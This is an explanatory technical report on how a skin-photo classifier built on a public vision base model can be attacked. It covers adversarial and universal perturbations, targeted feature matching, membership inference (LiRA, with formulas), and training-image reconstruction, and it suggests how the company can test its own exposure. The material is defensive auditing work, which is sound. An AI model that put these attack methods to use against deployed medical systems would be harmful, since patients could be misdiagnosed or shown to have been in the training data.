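The attack succeeded less often on a larger network, averaging 93.07% over four datasets on a small AugReg transformer and 75.25% on a large one, both fully fine-tuned. This trend is tentative because the comparison's figures for the middle size don't match those in the paper's main results. The researchers also tried a base model that its developers had trained to resist altered images, and the success rate fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

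### Reading a success rate

Zheng and colleagues define success as the share of errors over the whole test set, so the rates above 90% include photographs the product would have misjudged without the attack. The fully fine-tuned models made errors on 14.2% of unaltered images on average, and on many more in hard tasks. The MAE model for recognising aircraft types was wrong on 51.76% of unaltered images.

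A reader can correct for this. If a is the product's accuracy on unaltered images and s is the reported success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturned is at least

$$\frac{s - (1 - a)}{a}$$

For the aircraft model, a is 48.24% and s is 99.07%, so the corrected value is at least 98%. For DINO on house numbers, the corrected values are 35%, 77% and 90%, close to the published ones. Ordinary errors inflate the headline averages but don't account for the attack's strength.

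The attack's scores also depend on the number of classes. A product that guesses at random among ten equally common classes is wrong 90% of the time, and so is one that gives every photograph the same label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, the attack on MAE products scored 89.92%, 90.52% and 89.98%. On pet breeds it scored 97.30% after both LoRA and AdaptFormer, and with 37 breeds, giving every image the same label would be wrong 97.3% of the time. These matches suggest that the altered images lost the features that distinguished them, and that the products gave nearly all of them the same label.

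For the skin service, a 90% success rate would therefore mean that the answers carry no information, not that the attacker can choose them. The same rate could come from a product that labels every altered photograph "melanoma", which causes false alarms but misses no cancers, or from one that labels them all "ordinary mole", which misses every cancer.

### Why the studies disagree about full fine-tuning

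Arakelyan's surrogates did badly against fully fine-tuned products, while Zheng's attack averaged 93%. Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of attack. The surrogate attack targets the output of a stand-in product. That output depends on the final layers and the head, which two full fine-tuning runs can change in different ways. Zheng's attack targets the base's internal features and chooses the weakest layers for each photograph. Arakelyan's attack on the base alone is more like Zheng's, and according to the paper it also held up after full fine-tuning.

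The remaining differences all make Zheng's numbers higher or harder to compare. Zheng allowed changes of 10/255, tuned the settings of each attack and published the best results, which an attacker could match only by trying many settings on the product. Arakelyan kept standard settings and mostly reported how far each attack fell short of a white-box one, so Arakelyan's shortfall and Zheng's error rate can describe the same product. The networks also differ, since most of Arakelyan's were older convolutional models, including several versions of AlexNet.

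The difference between the new task and the base model's original training probably plays a part. House numbers look little like the photographs DINO was trained on, so full fine-tuning may have had to change more of the network. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack still succeeded 84% of the time on an MAE model fully fine-tuned on the same house numbers, and 90% of the time on the AugReg model. Skin photographs are also unlike everyday pictures, and neither study used medical images.

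Zheng's networks are more similar to the skin service's, so full fine-tuning shouldn't count as protection until the company has tested it. Neither study compares all three depths of fine-tuning, since Arakelyan left out adapters and Zheng left out head-only tuning.

### One pattern for every photograph

The attacks described so far compute a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that can be added to any image. This is more convenient when the attacker can't process photographs one at a time or doesn't have them in advance. Zheng and colleagues describe two methods for making one from a public base. PAP searches for a pattern that makes the features in the early layers as large as possible, using images from the base model's training data. AdvEncoder trains a second network to generate the pattern.

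Tuning depth affected PAP much more than it affected the image-by-image attack. On products built from DINO, PAP's average success rate was 23% after full fine-tuning, 49% after LoRA and 57% after AdaptFormer. Subtracting the errors those products made on unaltered images leaves about 11, 36 and 41 percentage points, so about half of PAP's apparent success against the fully fine-tuned products was ordinary error.

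The choice of base mattered even more. PAP fooled products built from MAE about 95% of the time at every depth, probably because MAE is weakest in the early layers that PAP attacks. A company that chose its base for accuracy alone would have had no reason to notice this weakness.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker who wants a melanoma to pass as an ordinary mole has to control what the image's features change to. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 2018 idea of copying another image's features. The attacker picks a "threat image", such as a public photograph of an ordinary mole, and trains a generator to alter any other picture so that its features match. The training loss is twice the distance between the two sets of features plus the size of the visible change. If the base is frozen, images with closely matching features get the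 same label, as in the fingerprinting attack.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the product gave the altered picture the threat image's label. They tested small encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with ten different methods. When the generator was also trained on CIFAR-10 and the product classified animals, the average success rate was 61%, ranging from 21% to 98% across encoders. When the generator was trained on the same animal dataset as the product, the average was 98%. Public skin photographs should therefore help an attacker here too, though results from encoders this small are weak evidence about a network with 86 million parameters.

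### When the attacker has the wrong base

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, found an extreme case of an attack that works on only one network. They started from a white image and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping each change that brought the image's features closer to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts, the image was still nearly blank, with a few coloured dots, but the network matched it to text such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". An image counted as a success if its intended target ranked first among 1,000.

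Images made on one version of CLIP succeeded 93.9% of the time on that version, 1.1% on another version that differs in cutting pictures into larger patches, and 0.6% on DINOv3. Images made on DINOv3 succeeded 85.5% of the time on DINOv3 and 0.2% on CLIP. The success rate expected by chance is 0.1%.

Guessing the wrong base lowers the success rate of an ordinary attack less than it does for the dotted images. Those images have to hit one exact target out of 1,000, and they are so fragile that mild compression or cropping usually spoils them. Getting a model to misclassify a real photograph as any wrong answer is far easier, and such attacks transfer better. In the tests on synthetic-image detectors, images made on CLIP or Swin fooled a detector built on the other about 56% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for the correct base. Images made on either one fooled the DINOv2 detector only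 8% to 10% of the time, while images made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%.

Within the CLIP family, an attack can transfer even between very different architectures. Hu, Gu and colleagues (*As Firm As Their Foundations*, 2024) used one CLIP encoder to alter images within a limit of 8/255, pushing the features of every patch away from the original in every layer. They randomly resized the images during the search so that the changes wouldn't depend on one scale, then tested them on more than 20 systems built on CLIP.

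For systems that outline the objects in a picture, the researchers measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 as a perfect score. The score of one system built on the same type of encoder fell from 54.1 to 6.1. Scores also fell for systems built on a larger transformer (57.7 to 14.4) and on two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 (51.8 to 8.8) and a large ConvNeXt (57.0 to 24.8). The attack transferred much less well when Hu and colleagues made the images on encoders that had the same architecture but were trained to classify pictures. A shared training method seems to matter more here than a shared architecture.

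An attacker who has narrowed the skin service's base to a few related models may therefore not need to know exactly which one it uses. They could try each candidate, or search for one image that disturbs the features of all of them. How well this works within the DINOv3 family is unknown, and the low transfer rates onto DINOv2 were for images made with networks outside its family.

### Products that share an encoder

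Products with private components much larger than a ten-class head have the same weakness. Zheng's attack reduced the score of a full object detector from 51.5 to 35.6 and that of an outlining system from 48.1 to 15.5, both built on MAE. The detector kept more than two thirds of its score, so a complicated head may reduce the damage.

Many systems that answer questions about pictures pass features from a public vision encoder, often CLIP, to a language model. In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked only the encoder and report that this cut the systems' scores on various tasks by 75.1% on average. In their comparison with other methods, they used a limit of 2/255, a fifth of Zheng's. They found that an attack that only pushes features away from the original tends to concentrate on a few patches, so it may miss the part of the picture the question is about. Their attack also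 pulls the features towards the average of a group of very different images, and gives more weight to the patches the encoder relies on most. It recalculates those weights halfway through because the encoder's attention has shifted by then.

Adding a language model to a vision system can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. In Hu's tests, the accuracy of LLaVA, a public system of this kind, on questions about pictures fell only from 54.1% to 37.6%, perhaps because such systems can guess many answers from the wording of the question. If the skin company replaced its ten-class head with a language model that writes a short report, it would still need to run the same tests on the encoder.

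### Running the test on the skin service

The company can measure its own exposure with a few hundred labelled photographs from outside the training set. It should choose ones the product classifies correctly, so that ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks, and use the public base to make altered versions at several limits on pixel change, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The success rate at each limit is the share of answers that change. With 200 photographs and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With only 20 photographs per class, it is about 22 points, which is too wide to tell whether melanoma is more exposed than eczema, so the classes that matter most need more images.

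It is worth comparing several versions of the attack. Adding random noise of the same size shows how many answers change without an attack. The base-only attack shows how often someone with only the public weights can fool the product. It should cover early, middle and late layers, since the weakest ones vary. Adding a head trained on public skin photographs shows how much better a more careful attacker would do. The company can also use its own weights to run a white-box attack, which gives a rough upper limit on the attack's success. Outsiders could approach that limit if they managed to copy the product closely.

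The altered images should go through the same upload process as a customer's photographs, including any compression and resizing. If the attack succeeds on the bare model but fails on the live service, the company should repeat it with those steps included in the search before concluding that they protect the service. Hu's use of random resizing shows that an attacker can prepare for them.

A company that hasn't decided on a tuning depth can tune the same base on its 5,000 images at all three depths and attack each version the same way. It should record each version's accuracy alongside the attack's success rate. For each wrong answer, it should also record the photograph's true class and the class the product gave, because an average would count a melanoma reported as a mole the same as a harmless mix-up.

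## Testing whether the product reveals who was in its training data

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of someone's mole and wants to know whether the skin company trained on it. They can upload the photograph unaltered and see how confident the product is. A network is often more confident about images from its training set, so an unusually high score suggests that this photograph was among the 5,000. Learning this can do harm. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a company trained a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's records were in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

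Membership inference tests whether a particular photograph was in the training data. The attacker must already have the photograph, so the attack doesn't recover any images. It can take only one query per photograph, and that query looks like any other customer's upload.

### Why high confidence isn't enough

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on randomly drawn images, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those images or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and collect similar images, and has to work out which kind they received.

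The simplest strategy is to label a picture a "member" of the training set whenever the model is confident in the correct class. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures on which the model was most confident, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. Some pictures are so easy that almost any model is confident about them, even without training on them. The strategy was good only at recognising non-members at the other extreme, where the 1% of pictures with the lowest confidence were all non-members.

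An attack's average accuracy over all images can therefore hide the fact that it exposes a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first exposes anyone. The AUC has a similar problem because it also averages over cases where the attacker wrongly identifies huge numbers of people as being in the training data.

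Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of training images the attack correctly flags, and the FPR is the share of other images it flags by mistake. Suppose an attacker holds 500,000 skin photographs, including the 5,000 the company trained on. At an FPR of 10%, the attack wrongly flags 49,500 photographs, so even if it also flagged all 5,000 training images, they would be heavily outnumbered. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags 495. The confidence strategy described above found no training images at that rate.

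### The likelihood ratio attack

Some images are easier to classify than others, so an attacker needs to know how confident a model would be about the target photograph if it had trained on it and if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates both by training imitations of the product, called shadow models. Half of them train on the target photograph and half don't.

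The attacker shows the photograph to every shadow model and records the probability p that each one gives to the correct class. They convert it to log-odds:

$$t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds spread out the high probabilities, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. They also tend to follow a normal curve, which means the attacker needs only a mean and a spread for each half of the shadow models. Finally, they query the product once and compare how well its log-odds fit the two curves:

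$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(t;\,\mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(t;\,\mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

Say the skin service gives a melanoma photograph a probability of 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. The shadow models that trained on the photograph average 4.5, the others average 2.5, and both groups have a spread of 1. The ratio is then

$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(4.6-2.5)^2 - (4.6-4.5)^2}{2}\right) \approx 9$$

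The product's answer is nine times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not. The attacker's confidence should also depend on how likely membership was beforehand. If that probability was 50%, the answer raises it to 90%. If only one in a hundred of the attacker's photographs was in the training set, the answer raises it from 1% to 8%, because non-members are so common that many of them will get a similar answer by chance.

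A photograph that the company didn't train on would reach log-odds of 4.6 about 1.8% of the time. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the attacker has to raise the threshold for this photograph to about 5.6, a probability of 0.996. If the photograph was in the training set, its log-odds would exceed that threshold only 14% of the time.

If both curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test based on the same score finds more members at the same FPR. But the normal curve is an approximation, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) warns that the test may not be optimal when the real scores don't follow it. Even so, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes LiRA as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

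### What knowing the base contributes

A shadow model is useful only if it behaves like the product. If the skin company tuned only the head, an attacker who knows the base needs to imitate only the head. If the company fine-tuned more of the model, the shadow models at least start from the same weights as the product did.

Knowing the base model also reduces the compute the attack needs. With head-only tuning, the attacker can reuse one stored set of features for every shadow head. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues did this in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024), training each model in between a few minutes and an hour on ordinary eight-core processors. At that rate, 64 shadow models take less than three days on one machine. They also trained 257 models with small adapters in under 24 hours on one graphics card. Full fine-tuning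 takes more compute per model because the features change during training, so the attacker can't reuse stored ones.

The attacker still needs suitable photographs and a good guess at the company's training settings. Researchers usually test LiRA on the assumption that the attacker knows the size of the training set, the settings and the kind of data. Someone working from public skin photographs knows less, so published success rates may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

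### Seven attacks on fine-tuned models

*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2025) compared seven attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, a set of small microscope images of lymph node tissue with or without tumour. The base models were a vision transformer the same size as the skin service's and a ResNet-50, both trained on a large version of ImageNet.

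The attacks differ in what they compare and what the attacker must know. RMIA uses shadow models and tests whether the target image fits the model better than other images from the same population do. Trajectory-MIA distils the product into a new network and records how the loss on the target image changes during distillation. ML-Leaks trains a classifier on the highest probabilities output by a single shadow model. QMIA and Attack-P need no shadow models. QMIA uses images known to be outside the training set to learn a separate confidence threshold for each image, while Attack-P uses one threshold for all images. IHA is a white-box attack that also requires every training image except the one being tested, so it suits an internal audit better than an outside attacker.

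The following figures are for the vision transformer with head-only tuning and 512 images per class, almost the same number as the skin service has. Each is the median over ten runs of the share of members found.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% FPR | CIFAR-10, 0.1% FPR | Tissue, 1% FPR | Tissue, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, 64 shadow models | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| RMIA, 64 shadow models | 5% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
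| Trajectory-MIA | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| QMIA | 3% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| IHA | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Attack-P | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ML-Leaks | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Attack-P and ML-Leaks did no better than chance here. A company that tested its product only with these simpler attacks would wrongly conclude that the product reveals nothing about who was in its training data.

LiRA was the best or joint best attack in most settings. With CIFAR-100 and eight images per class, however, RMIA found 99% of members at a 1% FPR and LiRA found 97%. On the tissue images, IHA did best with 8,192 or more images per class. At 16,384 it found 5% of members at a 1% FPR, while LiRA found 1%, which is no better than chance. IHA's results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a large dataset can look safe from outsiders and still be exposed to someone with inside knowledge. This matters less for the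 skin service, which has too few images per class.

Trajectory-MIA nearly matched LiRA on CIFAR-10 with far fewer shadow models, but its distillation step needed about 20,000 extra images to work well. LiRA needs enough shadow models to estimate its curves. With 256 images per class, it found only 1% of members at a 1% FPR when it used four shadow models, 6% with 16 and 11% with 64, and using more than 64 hardly helped.

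### How the number of images per class matters

One image has less influence on a model when there are many others like it. Tobaben and colleagues turned this into a formula, starting with a simplified classifier that averages the features of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average it resembles most. If a class has S training images, adding one particular image shifts its own score by an amount proportional to 1/S. The score also varies randomly with the choice of the other images, by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The distance between LiRA's two curves, measured in spreads, is therefore

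$$\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sigma} \propto \frac{1/S}{1/\sqrt{S}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The attack's advantage over chance (TPR minus FPR) shrinks at about the same rate. Under this model, images further from their class average are also easier to identify as training data, so an unusual-looking melanoma would be more exposed than a typical one.

Tobaben and colleagues then measured LiRA's success against real products with a head trained on a frozen vision transformer, using six datasets and 256 shadow models. For C classes and an FPR of 0.1%, the best fit was

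$$\log_{10}(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) = -0.627\log_{10}S + 0.300\log_{10}C - 0.173$$

The skin service has ten classes with 500 images each, which is within the range tested. The ten-class datasets were CIFAR-10, with 8 to 2,048 images per class, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, with 8 to 512. The formula gives a TPR of 2.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. Versions fitted to higher FPRs give TPRs of 6.8% at 1% and 21% at 10%.

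The measurements closest to this case agree fairly well. With 512 images per class and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 3.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 3.7% on EuroSAT, and Bai's figure for CIFAR-10 was 5%. At 3% to 5%, an attacker could correctly flag 150 to 250 of the company's 5,000 photographs. In the pool of 500,000 described earlier, the attacker would also wrongly flag 495 non-members, so false alarms would outnumber correct flags. If the attacker had already narrowed the search to photographs with an even chance of membership, about 97% of those flagged would be members.

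Collecting more images reduces the attacker's advantage slowly. According to the formula, the company would need about 1,500 images per class to halve it. More classes make the attack easier, though this trend was less regular.

The average also understates the risk to the most exposed patients. Tobaben and colleagues measured how exposed each tissue image was at a 10% false positive rate. Halving the average advantage at that rate takes about four times as many images per class, but halving it for the most exposed image would take about 13 times as many. Even with tens of thousands of images per class, a few patients could remain much easier to identify than the rest.

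It's uncertain how well the formula fits skin photographs. Tobaben and colleagues chose datasets on which their classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy, and those trained on the largest versions of the two ten-class datasets reached about 97%. A skin classifier with a harder task could be more or less exposed. The figures also apply to an attacker who knows the company's training settings but none of the other training images, and to a base model that nobody has altered to make it reveal more.

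### Whether deeper fine-tuning reveals more

Bai and colleagues conclude that the tuning method makes little difference to the strongest attacks, and suggest that developers choose one mainly for accuracy. They tested head-only tuning, full fine-tuning and FiLM, a form of adapter tuning that rescales and shifts the numbers inside a frozen network. Their results support the conclusion for FiLM but not for full fine-tuning.

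The table gives LiRA's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate against a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It includes Tobaben's measurements because two of Bai's head-only figures are doubtful. Those two, for 256 and 1,024 images per class, are identical to Bai's figures for the vision transformer, so they may have come from the wrong network.

| Images per class | Head-only (Bai) | Head-only (Tobaben) | FiLM (Bai) | Full fine-tuning (Bai) |
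|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51% | 53% | 73% | 98% |
| 64 | 22% | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| 256 | 10% (doubtful) | 15% | 14% | 20% |
| 1,024 | 5% (doubtful) | 8% | 6% | 14% |

Full fine-tuning revealed more members than head-only training at every training-set size. The gap was very large with 64 images per class, and smaller but still clear with 1,024. Tobaben and colleagues attacked their head-only products with four times as many shadow models, which should slightly help the attack, so the real gap may be a little wider. At the stricter 0.1% FPR, with 256 images per class, LiRA found 13% of members after full fine-tuning, compared with 8.6% in Tobaben's head-only products. With 1,024 images per class, it found 7% and 3.8%, respectively.

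The skin service's 500 images per class fall between those two sizes. If the transformer behaved like this ResNet-50, full fine-tuning would expose between 7% and 13% of the patients' photographs, or 350 to 650, at the 0.1% rate. This estimate is rough because Bai and colleagues ran only five repeats and didn't try full fine-tuning on the transformer.

FiLM did not consistently reveal more or fewer training-set members than head-only tuning. Using a ResNet-50 and the 1% rate again, Tobaben tested tissue images with 256 per class and found that FiLM revealed 16.4% of members and head-only tuning revealed 7.6%. Bai and colleagues got 13.5% for both methods with the same dataset and size. On satellite images with eight per class, FiLM revealed 38.8% and head-only tuning revealed 51.7%. The tests didn't include LoRA or AdaptFormer, which might behave differently because they change the network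 in other ways.

An older experiment by Zou and colleagues also suggests that depth matters. They started from a ResNet20 trained on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, and fine-tuned it on other images while freezing between one and five blocks of layers. The attack worked less well with each additional frozen block. Their explanation is that a network memorises its training images less easily when its later layers can't change.

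None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of depth. Bai and colleagues searched for good training settings before training their products, so the step size and length of training could also differ between tuning methods. A product fully fine-tuned with very small steps might reveal less than these figures suggest.

### What a high AUC leaves out

Zou and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuned models reveal their training data. With full fine-tuning, their attack reached an AUC of 95% on CIFAR-100 and above 99% on flowers and celebrity faces. These figures can't be compared directly with LiRA's few percent, which is not an AUC.

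On CIFAR-100, the attack found essentially all the members and was 85% accurate overall, so almost all its errors must have been false alarms. The reported precision implies a false positive rate of about 32%. An attacker who used the same threshold on the pool of 500,000 skin photographs would wrongly flag nearly 160,000. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the published figures don't show how many members the attack would still find.

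The face dataset also had only 100 photographs per person, and Zou and colleagues trained each product on fewer than half of them. Any attack should work better against a product trained on so few images per class than against the skin service. The 2020 results therefore establish that the risk exists, but they can't be used to estimate its size for a product with 500 images per class.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong base

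LiRA compares the product with shadow models, so its results can be wrong if the shadow models differ from the product. In the worked example, suppose the attacker uses the wrong base and the shadow models come out less confident, with means of 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 4.5 and 2.5. The product's log-odds of 4.6 would then give a ratio of about 67 instead of 9. The attacker would be much too sure of membership, and many non-members would also exceed the threshold.

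Some of the error will vary from image to image, because a different base model will do well on different photographs. The attacker could correct an error that was the same for every photograph by testing known non-members and raising the threshold, but that single adjustment can't remove the part that varies.

Zou and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect. They used a shadow model built on VGG16 to attack products built on ResNet20, which has a different architecture, and the AUC fell by at most three percentage points. On CIFAR-100 it fell only from 95.4% to 94.7%. This suggests that the attack can work even when the attacker guesses the wrong base model, but both networks had learned from the same Caltech101 pictures before fine-tuning. They also used full fine-tuning and reported no TPR at a low FPR, where small errors in the curves matter most.

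Neither Tobaben's study nor Bai's tested LiRA with the wrong base, so the benefit of knowing the right one is unmeasured. It's probably largest for head-only products, where the right base reproduces the features exactly. Chen's fingerprinting attack identified the base most reliably for these same products, so hiding the base may not help much.

### How models trained from scratch differ

A model that starts from public weights can already recognise shapes and textures, so it may need to memorise less of the private data. Tobaben and colleagues compared their formula with Carlini's published results for models trained from scratch, and it underestimated the exposure. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images per class, a model trained from scratch revealed about 8.4% of its training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With 2,048 images per class, a frozen transformer with a trained head revealed 1.3%.

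Differences in the attack may explain part of this gap. Carlini and colleagues queried each model with several altered copies of every image, such as mirrored ones, but Tobaben and colleagues didn't. Bai and colleagues later tested that technique on head-only products, where it hardly helped. With 256 images per class, LiRA identified 6% of members at a 1% FPR both with and without the extra copies. The settings that worked for RMIA against models trained from scratch were also unreliable against fine-tuned ones.

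Full fine-tuning probably lies between head-only tuning and training from scratch, but Bai and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch in only one experiment, because running more would have been too expensive.

### What the product reveals about the base model's data

A fine-tuned product can also reveal which images its base model trained on, but Zou and colleagues didn't find this effect when they tested for it. Their attack on the original Caltech101 data had an AUC between 49.5% and 52.8%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that a fine-tuned model wouldn't reveal whether an image was in the base model's training set.

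Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, showed that a stronger attack could succeed. The product may have no label for what the tested image shows, such as a dugong. But Abascal and colleagues found that if the base model had trained on a particular dugong picture, the product gave higher probabilities to "elephant" and "platypus" for that picture, while the probability of "scissors" barely changed. Their attack, TMI, therefore uses the probabilities of all the labels together.

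The attacker trains many base models from scratch, about half of them with the target image, and fine-tunes each one for the product's task. The attacker then runs several slightly cropped and flipped versions of the image through each of these shadow models and records the probabilities. With 128 shadow models, this gave 1,024 sets of probabilities per image. The attacker uses them to train a small classifier to distinguish models trained with the image from those trained without it, then applies the classifier to the product's output for that image.

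Abascal and colleagues trained base models on CIFAR-100, froze them, and added a head that sorted CIFAR-100 pictures into broader categories. TMI identified 5.7% of the base model's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 16.1% at a rate of 1%. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 for an attacker who could query the base model directly. This was the image task most favourable to the attacker, because the product's task was so similar to the base model's. Zou and colleagues used one shadow model and changed every weight, which could explain why they found nothing.

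TMI adds little risk for the skin service, because anyone who wants to know what the public base model was trained on can download the model and attack it directly. TMI matters more when a company fine-tunes a base model that its supplier keeps private. It also matters for a patient whose photograph was already in the base model's training data, because protecting the 5,000 images during fine-tuning, with differential privacy for example, doesn't protect what the base model already learned from that photograph.

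The cost of repeated training also limits the attack. Abascal and colleagues could train their small image networks 129 times, but they used a public base model for their language model tests because they couldn't afford to train their own. Almost no attacker could afford to repeat a DINOv3-sized training run 129 times.

### Running the test on the skin service

The skin company can test its product more thoroughly than an outsider could, because it knows the base model, training settings and images. For a head-only product, it can train 65 heads on different random halves of a pool of photographs and attack each one using the other 64 as shadow models. Each photograph then appears in about half of the training sets, so the company gets both curves for every photograph. If the company fully fine-tuned the product, it has to fully fine-tune the shadow models too, because a head-only test would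 probably underestimate the exposure.

To train each head on 500 images per class, the company needs a pool of about 10,000 photographs. If it has only its original 5,000, each head will train on about 250 per class and reveal more about its training data than the real product does. Tobaben's formula suggests that this would overstate the attacker's advantage at the 0.1% rate by a factor of about 1.5. Adding public photographs to reach 10,000 is risky if they differ in lighting or camera, because the attack may detect where a photograph came from instead of whether it was in the training data. If the pool contains several photographs of the same patient, the company should keep them together when it splits the data, since the test is meant to measure whether the product reveals that a patient was in the training data.

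Measuring a very low FPR requires many non-members. With 5,000 of them, an FPR of 0.1% means only five false alarms, so the result for a single head could easily be off by nearly half. Averaging over all 65 heads makes the result steadier. The company should report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, and give separate figures for each class and for the most exposed photographs.

The company can estimate an outsider's chances of success by repeating the attack with shadow models trained on public skin photographs, first starting from the product's exact base model and then from a closely related one. The difference between the two results would measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the exact base.

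## Testing whether training images can be reconstructed

Reconstruction would be worse for patients than membership inference, because the attacker would obtain a photograph they had never seen. But researchers use "inversion" for three different results, and only one shows that a patient's photograph leaked.

### Three results called inversion

An attacker can most easily obtain a typical image of a class, by searching for a picture to which the product gives the highest possible probability of, say, melanoma. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) write in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that attackers usually search among the outputs of an image generator, which keeps the result realistic. In face recognition, the result can expose someone because each class is one person. The skin service's melanoma class covers 500 photographs, so a typical image of melanoma reveals little about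 any one patient.

Feature inversion recovers a picture from the 768 numbers that represent one image. This can expose the person in that image, but it reveals nothing about the training data unless the image was part of that data.

Training-image reconstruction uses the product's weights to recover a picture the company trained on. To show a leak, the auditor has to match the recovered picture to a particular training record, because general resemblance to the training data isn't enough. *TLDR* calls the images it recovers from a classifier's weights "training-like", a term that could also describe a convincing but invented image of a mole.

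### From the head's weights to features

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked products with a frozen base. Their attacker has the public base and the head's weights. In the first of two stages, the attacker recovers features of training images from the head.

Write u_i = f(x_i) for the features of training image i, y_i for its correct class, and θ for the list of all the head's weights. The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

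$$M(u_i, y_i; \theta) = z_{y_i} - \max_{k \neq y_i} z_k$$

Training pushes the margins up, while weight decay, a common training setting, keeps shrinking every weight towards zero. Late in training the two roughly balance, and the weights then approximately satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, \nabla_\theta M(u_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here n is the number of training images. The gradient ∇_θ M gives the rate at which the margin changes with each weight, and λ_i ≥ 0 measures how strongly image i still influences the weights. An image that the head classifies easily has a λ_i near zero, so it has almost no effect on the weights.

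The attacker knows θ but none of the images, so they look for made-up features that would produce the same weights:

$$\min_{\hat u_j,\, \lambda_j} \Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j \, \nabla_\theta M(\hat u_j, \hat y_j; \theta) \Big\rVert^2$$

Each û_j is a candidate list of 768 features that starts as random noise, and ŷ_j is the class the attacker assigns to it. The number of candidates, m, should be at least twice n. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) introduced this search for two-class networks and found that some candidates turn into training images while others stay noise. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended it to several classes in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, and a test of the skin service would need that extension.

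### From features to pictures

The second stage is feature inversion. For each promising candidate û, the attacker searches for an image whose features in the public base point in the same direction:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x} \cos\big(f(x), \hat u\big)$$

The cosine ignores the length of the feature list, which the first stage often gets wrong.

Changing pixels freely tends to produce noise with the right features, like the artificial images in the fingerprinting attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same problem with ordinary CLIP and DINO models. Oz and colleagues avoided it by generating the image with a second, untrained network and adjusting that network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network produces smooth shapes more readily than noise. Generating one image took about 30 minutes on a V100 graphics card.

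The initial reconstruction method didn't work well for CLIP, so the researchers used an existing generator that turns CLIP features into pictures. Its images look natural, but they often show the same kind of object as the training photograph instead of reproducing the photograph itself. The researchers also scaled each candidate CLIP feature vector to the length of the real training image's vector, which an attacker wouldn't know.

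### What the attack recovered

Oz and colleagues tested four base models (ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP), all with 768 features. Each head had a hidden layer of 500 units between the features and the class scores. They trained most heads on only 100 photographs, either of food or of plants and animals. One head, trained on ten images of each of ten kinds of food, classified new photographs with 84% accuracy.

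Many of the recovered pictures clearly resembled particular training images. The reconstructions were best with ViT and DINO, while DINOv2 was harder to invert. Even when the researchers inverted the true features of a training image, the result could differ visibly from the photograph, so the second stage, inversion, often limited the quality of the reconstruction. The best matches came from images near the boundary between classes, as the equation predicts.

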